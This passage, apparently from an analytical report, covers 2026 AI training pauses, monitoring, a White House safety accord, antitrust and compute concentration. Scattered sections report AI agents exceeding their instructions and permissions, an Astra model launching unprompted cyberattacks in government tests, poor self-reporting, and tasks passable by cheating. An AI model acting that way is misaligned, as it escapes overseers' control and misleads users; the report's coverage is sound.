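The 20% resembles the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023, but it amounts to much less, between 3% and 12% of R&D compute in the example. It also goes to monitoring models, not to research into why they misbehave. One advantage over the earlier promise is that each run uses this compute automatically, so no safety team has to request it every quarter.

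OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). It also spent compute on investigating the July incident, and experts told Forlini that the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. In 2025, OpenAI spent $15 million on R&D about every seven hours. The investigation was therefore a small expense, but monitoring puts OpenAI at a lasting disadvantage against any rival that does without it.

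### Anthropic's answer

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if its models became more capable than it could control. In its revised policy, the company argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

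| Date in 2026 | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Discloses three incidents involving its models |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Pauses Astra work that falls below its new security standard |
| August 14 | Anthropic | Argues that its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Announces the two-week pause and holds its largest run |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Discloses that it had paused some training for several weeks |
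| September 3 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of September 21 | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most advanced models again |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 30 | Google | Gives the first Gemini 4 model to selected partners |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 14 statement accompanied a 186-page risk report, which revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. Anthropic thus told its rivals in one document that it had a stronger model than any it had released and saw no need to stop.

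Anthropic disclosed its own pause 17 days later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the July incidents, it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. For several weeks, it had also paused training in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better detector.

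Anthropic probably didn't pause training in response to OpenAI, although the dates make it look that way. Its pause lasted several weeks after the July incidents and was mostly over by August 31, so it must have begun well before OpenAI's announcement of August 18. Some of Anthropic's training was therefore probably on hold on the day it argued that it did not need a pause. The two positions are compatible, because the report concerned whether the growing abilities of Anthropic's models required a general halt, while the pause gave engineers time to repair particular environments. Still, outsiders learned of the pause only when most of it had ended.

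Anthropic had imposed a longer pause in April, when it froze all changes to the environments it used for production training for about a month after staff found they were creating environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and restored them only after repairs. In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, rotated some researchers out of model training and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work.

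The transfer of 150 engineers was a small refocusing on safety, involving less than 3% of the staff that Anthropic had by September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the transfer alongside the August measures, but Anthropic dates it to April, months before it disclosed the incidents. Anthropic therefore slowed some work without an obvious public push. The transfer did not prevent the incidents, because the effort had largely overlooked tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models.

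### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Every major AI developer reported security incidents over the summer, according to Axios. But by Nolan's count, Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers had apparently announced no pauses by early September. Google continued training Gemini 4 and began releasing it at the end of September.

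Meta had disclosed an incident of its own but seems to have gone in the opposite direction from OpenAI. PYMNTS published *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* the day after OpenAI's announcement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played down the danger of uncontrolled AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, called for giving safety measures time to catch up but did not publicly commit SpaceXAI to a halt.

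The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that a company did not slow down. Anthropic's August pause stayed private for weeks, and Google or a Chinese developer could have delayed a training run without telling anyone. To outsiders, a delay at a company that publishes little would look like an ordinary late release.

### Astra, "An Alien Mind" and a second halt

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay titled "An Alien Mind". He did not think any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

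On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how fast its own research was moving. AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work in its research organisation. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. One researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 a day. Most of this activity can continue when the largest training runs are halted, so researchers can prepare the next run during the pause. A short pause therefore harms the developer less, but it also slows AI development less.

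The pause did not visibly reduce demand for OpenAI's products. By September 11, demand for Astra was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This suggests that OpenAI could have used chips idled by a training pause to serve paying customers. A developer with more customers than it can serve may even earn more in the short run by pausing, but it loses out later, when its next model comes out after a rival's.

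The August measures did not solve OpenAI's problems with Astra. In a study published on September 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in tests than two of its predecessors. In simulations it launched cyberattacks unprompted at significantly higher rates, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The findings show that OpenAI ended the pause and released the model with a serious problem unsolved. The pause may still have helped, because the study doesn't show how Astra would have behaved without the extra training and checks.

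OpenAI paused training again in the week of September 21, after disclosing more cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, some involving government websites. This time the pause covered its most advanced models, and the company gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 28 it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its new head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short in staying within its permissions and reporting its work to users.

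Holding back a finished model costs a company more than pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, because the company has already paid for the training and gets no sales in return. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the setback delayed new Astra models by about two months at most.

### The case for a joint limit

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, rather than asking for separate pauses. Their statement was titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Kaplan, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours.

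The signers' main reason was that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can say how much faster progress would then become. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considered the statement the most important open letter in years, partly because so many senior people had been willing to sign. The signers asked only for the ability to slow down. They did not demand an immediate halt, and the statement did not commit any company to one.

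Amodei argues for pacing because institutions are not keeping up with AI. In a June essay he worried that early government measures were at least a year behind the technology and called for collective action, and in September he urged the leading companies to slow down. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. Within a company, it means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, which any management can do alone. Across the industry, it means preventing a race in which each company cuts corners because the others do, and for that Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" with government involvement.

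If the developers most willing to pause are also the most careful, a voluntary pause hands the lead to less careful companies, which is a strong argument for a joint limit. But any developer can use the same reasoning to keep going until everyone else agrees. Gizmodo (2026) accused the companies of claiming to support a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models. Anthropic's record supports a milder version of this charge, since the company slowed particular pieces of work but kept releasing models. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents.

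Some outsiders wanted firmer terms. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws argued that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that frontier AI development needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

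Pauses like those in August are hard to verify. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the pauses changed what some of those chips were doing, and customer demand would have kept OpenAI's chips busy either way. To confirm such a pause, an outsider would need records of individual training jobs, which assessors working inside the companies can see only in part.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, regarded pacing more as developers taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards than as a fixed delay. By that definition, an inspector would check whether a model had met the standard, not how long its developer had waited. Nobody would have to prove that a training run had stopped, but the inspector would need a reliable test of whether the model was safe. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that developers do not yet have such a test.

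### The White House accord

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers of control, under which developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

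The accord does not limit speed, compute or the size of training runs. It has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Hours earlier he had promised that the government would not limit AI development, so the request in "Pacing the Frontier" had failed for the moment. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei signed, but told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

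Trump's main reason was competition with China, and he described AI as a race with only one winner. The United States and China had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw little reason to go further while the United States was ahead. No Chinese company signed the accord, so even a strict version would have bound only part of the industry.

The accord might affect market concentration more than the race. Its text acknowledges that the four steps might later become law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that such a law would cost the large developers almost nothing, because they already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, while smaller competitors would have to build everything from scratch. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be about 7% of what a developer the size of MiniMax spends on R&D compute, and about 0.05%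 of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025. Legislators could avoid much of this disparity by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, as California does, though a small company trying to catch up would then face the cost just as it became a serious competitor.

According to the same article, the accord requires less than several signatories had publicly asked for that month. If the companies had wanted safety rules only to keep competitors out, they would have had little reason to seek binding federal oversight of themselves. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has nevertheless called their safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors.

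### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Ferguson's view matters because his agency helps enforce the antitrust laws, which limit what competing developers may agree to do. A company can pause alone without breaking these laws, but an agreement among competitors to produce less is among the most serious violations because it usually raises prices. Developers that agreed to delay their models could look much like manufacturers that agreed to close factories.

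A good motive may not make a joint AI pause lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The justices held that a company cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for a joint AI pause would be rather similar. Felstead (2026) raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had proposed a coordinated and verified pause.

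On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing down, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The two pauses are poor evidence of an agreement, since they differed in length and scope, and Anthropic disputed the need for a pause in the time between them. According to Siddiqui, Altman discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. That comes closer to what the law forbids, although proposing an agreement is different from making one.

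Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both had a point. Developers can share the design of a monitoring system, or publish what went wrong in an incident, with little legal risk. But it probably isn't legally safe for them to agree on when to train or release a model, and a common limit on development speed would require such an agreement.

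If a waiver let companies agree to train less, they could also agree to keep capacity short and prices high, because developers already have more demand for compute than they can serve. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two agreements apart. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the training limit itself. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law together, which may be one reason the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the government instead of each other.

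### The pauses and the race models

In Gan's model, when one of three developers nearly stops, its rivals slow a little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a credible commitment to go slowly to have a similar effect. The rivals' behaviour in August and September fits neither result well. Anthropic slowed some work, Google kept to its plans as far as outsiders can tell, and Meta may have sped up.

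The clearest reason for caution is that the pauses were tiny compared with the restraint in the models. Two weeks is under 3% of the 18 months that Gan's race lasts. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks, its average research share over the race would have fallen only from 50% to about 48.7%. Extrapolating from Gan's results for partial restraint suggests that each rival would respond by cutting its own share by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Outsiders could not detect so small a change or tell it apart from an ordinary delay.

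Rivals also had little chance to respond. OpenAI described its two-week pause after the fact, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of it was over. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result depends on competitors knowing about a commitment beforehand and believing it. OpenAI announced the hold on its largest run while it was still in force, but gave no end date. Competitors had no sign that OpenAI was falling behind when it released GPT-6 Astra two weeks later, and a rival planning its next model had more reason to react to that release than to the pause.

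Both companies that paused had suffered incidents, so each had its own reason to stop. Anthropic would probably have paused even if OpenAI had not, which makes it very hard to credit one company's restraint for the other's. Meta also had an incident but did not publicly pause.

Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm pauses to let safety catch up, better describes some of what happened. OpenAI paused its largest run when Astra appeared to have reached a threshold, and it kept working on models below that level. But OpenAI chose the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it and decided when to resume. Real competitors also can't see each other's technology the way the firms in the model can.

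The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI builders were converging on this view. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and soon afterwards had more customers than it could serve. A six-month pause might have ended very differently, because customers can switch models quickly and a rival would have had time to finish a new one. To learn how long a developer can wait, outsiders would need one to announce a long halt in advance, let them confirm it, and keep to it while competitors released better models.

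## Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI: challengers and the market for compute

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had the money and chips to build frontier models, but in 2025 their own models trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three trailing companies then each moved their AI researchers and compute towards fewer projects. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, built some of the world's largest data centres for itself and then rented much of that capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Market concentration depends partly on whether each of these four companies becomes another strong supplier of models or drops out.

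### Meta's protected laboratory

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg worried that Meta's AI teams were not producing the breakthroughs he wanted. Meta invested $15 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Alexandr Wang, who ran it, as its chief AI officer. Zuckerberg also offered leading researchers very large pay packages and promised their organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as much compute as any competitor had, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta set up a new unit, the TBD Lab, within that organisation.

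In October 2025 Wang cut about 600 of the organisation's several thousand jobs. According to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations*, the cuts affected FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, and the teams for AI products and infrastructure. They did not affect the TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Its recruits included Ananya Kumar from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines.

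Wang told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Brooks's arithmetic about pairs supports this. If the organisation had 3,000 people, losing 600 would remove a fifth of the staff but 36% of the possible pairs. However, most of those pairs never needed to talk, and the cuts fell outside the TBD Lab, the unit that Meta was building up. The cuts would have sped up the lab only if it had been waiting for other teams to agree or competing with them for chips.

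Meta had chips it could move to frontier work. At the end of 2025 it owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented. But by outside estimates, about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, so its frontier researchers probably had less compute than OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks Meta's use of compute may since have shifted strongly towards frontier work.

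Meta's results in 2026 were respectable but not leading. By August a Meta model ranked above Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest model Google released that summer, on the Artificial Analysis index of overall ability. Meta's models look weaker at coding. Amazon's December comparisons included Muse Spark Open, apparently an open version of a Meta model. It scored 86.3 on a test of professional work, close to GPT-6 Astra's 87.5, but only 5.1 on a demanding test of coding agents, where Astra scored 58.3. Companies often keep their best models closed, so Meta's strongest model may do better.

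### Amazon's single model

Amazon took the opposite approach at first, spreading its work across six research groups. It formed them almost at once when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed the company to compete at the frontier in 2023, according to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*. Rohit Prasad, who had run the Alexa voice assistant, led the organisation that included them. In December 2024 Amazon introduced the organisation's text, image and video models under the name Nova. The models cost a lot to run for what they delivered, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* (2026), and never became as well known as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

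Prasad left at the end of 2025. His successor, Peter DeSantis, moved engineers and compute to a few large efforts and soon, in effect, to Frontier Model Research alone, a group Amazon had set up for longer-term work. Its leader, Pieter Abbeel, had joined Amazon from the robotics start-up Covariant.

In July 2026 Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs and closed its AGI Lab, an 80-person research group in San Francisco. It also stopped developing the Nova Premier and Omni models, the Reel video generator and the Canvas image generator, though existing customers could keep using them. Amazon kept two smaller Nova models, a service for customising models and a tool for building agents. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, a spokesperson denied that the company was retreating and told Reuters it was also investing in "the next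 generation of frontier model research".

Amazon created the AGI Lab in 2024 by hiring most of the founders of Adept, including David Luan. Luan blamed Google's failure to build GPT-3 on spreading chips across too many researchers. He left Amazon in February 2026. Five months later, Amazon closed the lab, concentrating its resources roughly as he thought Google should have done.

The single effort produced Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, 2026. Ergo is an *open-weights* model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and a dozen other models on public tests and on private tasks from its own businesses.

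| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Chinese) | GPT-5.5 (closed, older) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's private tasks of very long duration | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
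| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

Ergo beats every other open model on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi beats it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests the most objective measure because it kept their tasks out of the training data. This makes them more reliable in one respect, since developers may train on tasks that resemble public tests. But Amazon also chose the private tasks from its own work, so a model built by its engineers might do well on them for reasons that would not help other customers. On both kinds of test, Ergo is far behind the best closed models on long or scientific tasks.

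Ergo is still much better than Amazon's previous position would have suggested. Amazon built the model's infrastructure from scratch in 11 months, according to the company's text, reprinted in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Work must therefore have begun around January 2026, soon after DeSantis took over. The cuts came half a year later, so they can't have prompted the project, though they may have freed chips and engineers for its later stages.

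Amazon doesn't need Ergo to be the leading model, because customers who download a model this large usually have to rent chips to run it, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, rents them out. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Ergo gives customers an alternative to Chinese open models at a similar price. On Amazon's coding tasks, it costs an average of $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for Kimi.

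Amazon's largest stake in frontier AI is in other companies' models. OpenAI has committed to buy $138 billion of compute from AWS, and Anthropic more than $100 billion. According to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue*, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, of which up to $20 billion depends on commercial milestones. If both companies spend the full amounts, Anthropic will pay AWS at least three dollars for every dollar Amazon invests in it. Amazon therefore benefits when Claude sells well, even if customers choose it over Ergo.

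### The end of AI Frontiers

Microsoft also relied on another company's models while trying to build its own. It has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. In November 2025 it formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had joined Microsoft from the start-up Inflection. In March 2026 chief executive Satya Nadella relieved Suleyman of direct responsibility for the Copilot assistant so he could concentrate on models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Nadella promised "the talent and compute" for the work.

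The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led its open language model OLMo. Ai2's main funder was already moving away from expensive model research, so these researchers might have left without Microsoft's offer. Ai2, which publishes its models in full, still lost senior staff to a company that builds mostly closed ones.

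In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in its research division, into Suleyman's organisation, Microsoft AI. Two months later the group's leader, John Langford, announced that he had left and that AI Frontiers was over. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) accepts much of the case for concentration. He helped found the group in 2023 because he thought a single researcher with a clever idea could no longer move fast enough or compare it with strong enough models to convince anyone. He also knew of at least four separate efforts to build a system for training models, an expensive duplication that merging AI teams could have reduced.

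Langford objected that the merger left no room for new ideas. He describes the philosophy of Microsoft AI's leaders as "scaling, and aggressively not research". A company that follows it works on bigger models and better data. He concedes that bigger models predict better, and that the returns on size are far easier to forecast than those on research. His counterexample is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design his group had worked on, which runs information through parts of a model repeatedly. Experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest that a variant might match an ordinary model twice its size.

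If that result held for frontier models, Anthropic could have halved the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. But Langford says only that the experiments "suggest" this, and many designs that look efficient in small models lose their advantage in large ones. A manager planning one large training run has good reason to prefer the method with the more predictable result. That choice hurts the company later if a rival finds the better design first.

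Microsoft has not publicly answered Langford, according to Mint's *Who is John Langford?*. The group's web page, last updated on September 14, says it is now part of Microsoft AI and continues to do frontier research. An anonymous commenter on Langford's blog described a similar experience after moving into Microsoft AI from another team, but this is weak evidence for his account. Langford also says that every other founding member of the group's leadership reached a similar conclusion. Losing all of them within a few months would be a poor result for a merger meant to bring researchers together.

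OpenAI refused Jerry Tworek compute because of a disagreement over which research to back. Langford, by contrast, describes Microsoft as doubting whether new research methods were worth backing at all. His account may be exaggerated, because Microsoft AI had produced seven models by mid-2026, and training new models requires experiments.

### SpaceXAI becomes a landlord

SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) concentrated on data centres. Its two main sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, together had the computing power of about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents by their peak speed.

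In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on all its cloud compute in 2025. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), even though it owns more AI compute than any other company.

Anthropic appears to be paying well above the usual rate. At $2 per chip-hour, $15 billion would rent about 856,000 H100s for a year, more than SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour. The true price is lower, because the deal includes part of Colossus 2 and the site is growing, but it is probably still above the usual rate.

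Anthropic can afford a high rent. In the first half of 2026, it took in nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Even at $5.70 an hour, almost three times the usual price, it would take in about $2.40 for each dollar of rent if customers bought everything the chips could serve. SpaceXAI would need a very popular model to earn as much from its own users as from renting out the chips. It therefore rented them to a competitor, the company with the most unmet demand.

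This shifted compute between competitors without a merger. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 1.19 million H100s and SpaceXAI had 615,000. Moving 300,000 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would leave Anthropic with 1.49 million and SpaceXAI with 315,000, increasing Anthropic's advantage from about two to one to nearly five to one. SpaceXAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100s, which could more than replace the capacity it gave up. For now, it has less capacity for its own models and a large income that does not depend on them.

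### Who uses the world's chips

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but many had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The table divides Epoch AI's September estimates for the five largest developers by both totals for running chips.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100s (90% range) | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
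|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI compute and that the five companies together probably used less than half. The numbers for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company reports how it divides its chips between frontier models and other uses. The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its investors. Much of the remaining compute runs smaller developers' models, open models, and systems that recommend posts or generate images.

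The largest developers' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers a simple projection. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the total triples, then after t years

their share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

That gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. This shows how quickly a small difference in growth adds up, but the trend probably can't hold for that long. Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow no faster than the chip industry. Growing fourfold a year would then require spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

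### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. Squaring gives large companies more weight. The index ranges from almost zero, for a market of many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index.

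In the hypothetical industry of four developers with 25% of the compute each, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If a fifth developer enters and all five have equal shares, it falls to 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of the original four merge instead, it rises to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Refocusing does not change any of these numbers, because the index depends only on each company's share of the compute, not on how the company uses it.

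Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry that AI models depend on.

| Layer | Largest supplier's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 |
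| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, of the Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

Models and cloud computing, the layers that receive most attention from regulators, are the least concentrated. Akimitsu's concentration figure for models is equivalent to a market split evenly among about nine companies. It is based on one day of traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many developers' models. Chinese open models handled about two-thirds of that traffic. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy Claude from Anthropic.

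Consumer chatbots are a much more concentrated market than the traffic on OpenRouter. In February 2026 ChatGPT had about 440 million daily users, Google's Gemini app 82 million and Microsoft's Copilot app 6 million, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower that The Indian Express published. Among those three apps alone, the shares are about 83%, 16% and 1%, and the index is roughly 7,200. Including every other chatbot would lower the index.

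Measured concentration in compute depends just as much on how the market is defined. The five developers in Epoch AI's table add only about 325 points to a concentration index covering all the world's running AI chips. If they were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, and renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic would raise it by about 140 points. US merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, but a rental is not a merger, and no court has defined these five developers as a market. Still, the calculation shows that contracts for compute can change the balance between developers as much as some mergers do.

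Akimitsu also explains when a concentrated supplier threatens its customers through price. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal that some chips need and that comes almost entirely from China, is such a small part of a chip's cost that the danger is losing the supply, since even a large price rise hardly matters. Compute, by contrast, made up about 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. If the rise of around 30% in chip rental prices that Epoch AI reported in spring 2026 had applied to every contract, it would have increased the company's costs by about 17%. Long-term contracts delay much of that effect.

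### What regulators found

A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In return for investing, the cloud companies received shares of the developers' revenue or ownership and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. FTC staff warned that such terms could make chips harder for other developers to get, make it costly for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies confidential information about competitors. The report did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

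The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether AI partnerships were mergers. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control the company. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but found it unlikely to reduce competition much. In a separate investigation of cloud computing, which ended in July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition in the UK was not working well and that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market.

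The partnerships have since loosened. By early 2026, OpenAI had signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft. Anthropic now rents compute from Amazon, Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and SpaceX. This eases the FTC staff's concern about exclusivity, but it may add to their concern about confidential information, because each new supplier learns something about the developer's needs.

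### Refocusing or control of chips

Refocusing might explain why so few companies have the best models. If every leading developer puts most of its compute into one programme, matching any of them costs more, and companies that can't afford it drop out. A competing explanation is that a few companies control the chips and data centres, and so decide who can compete.

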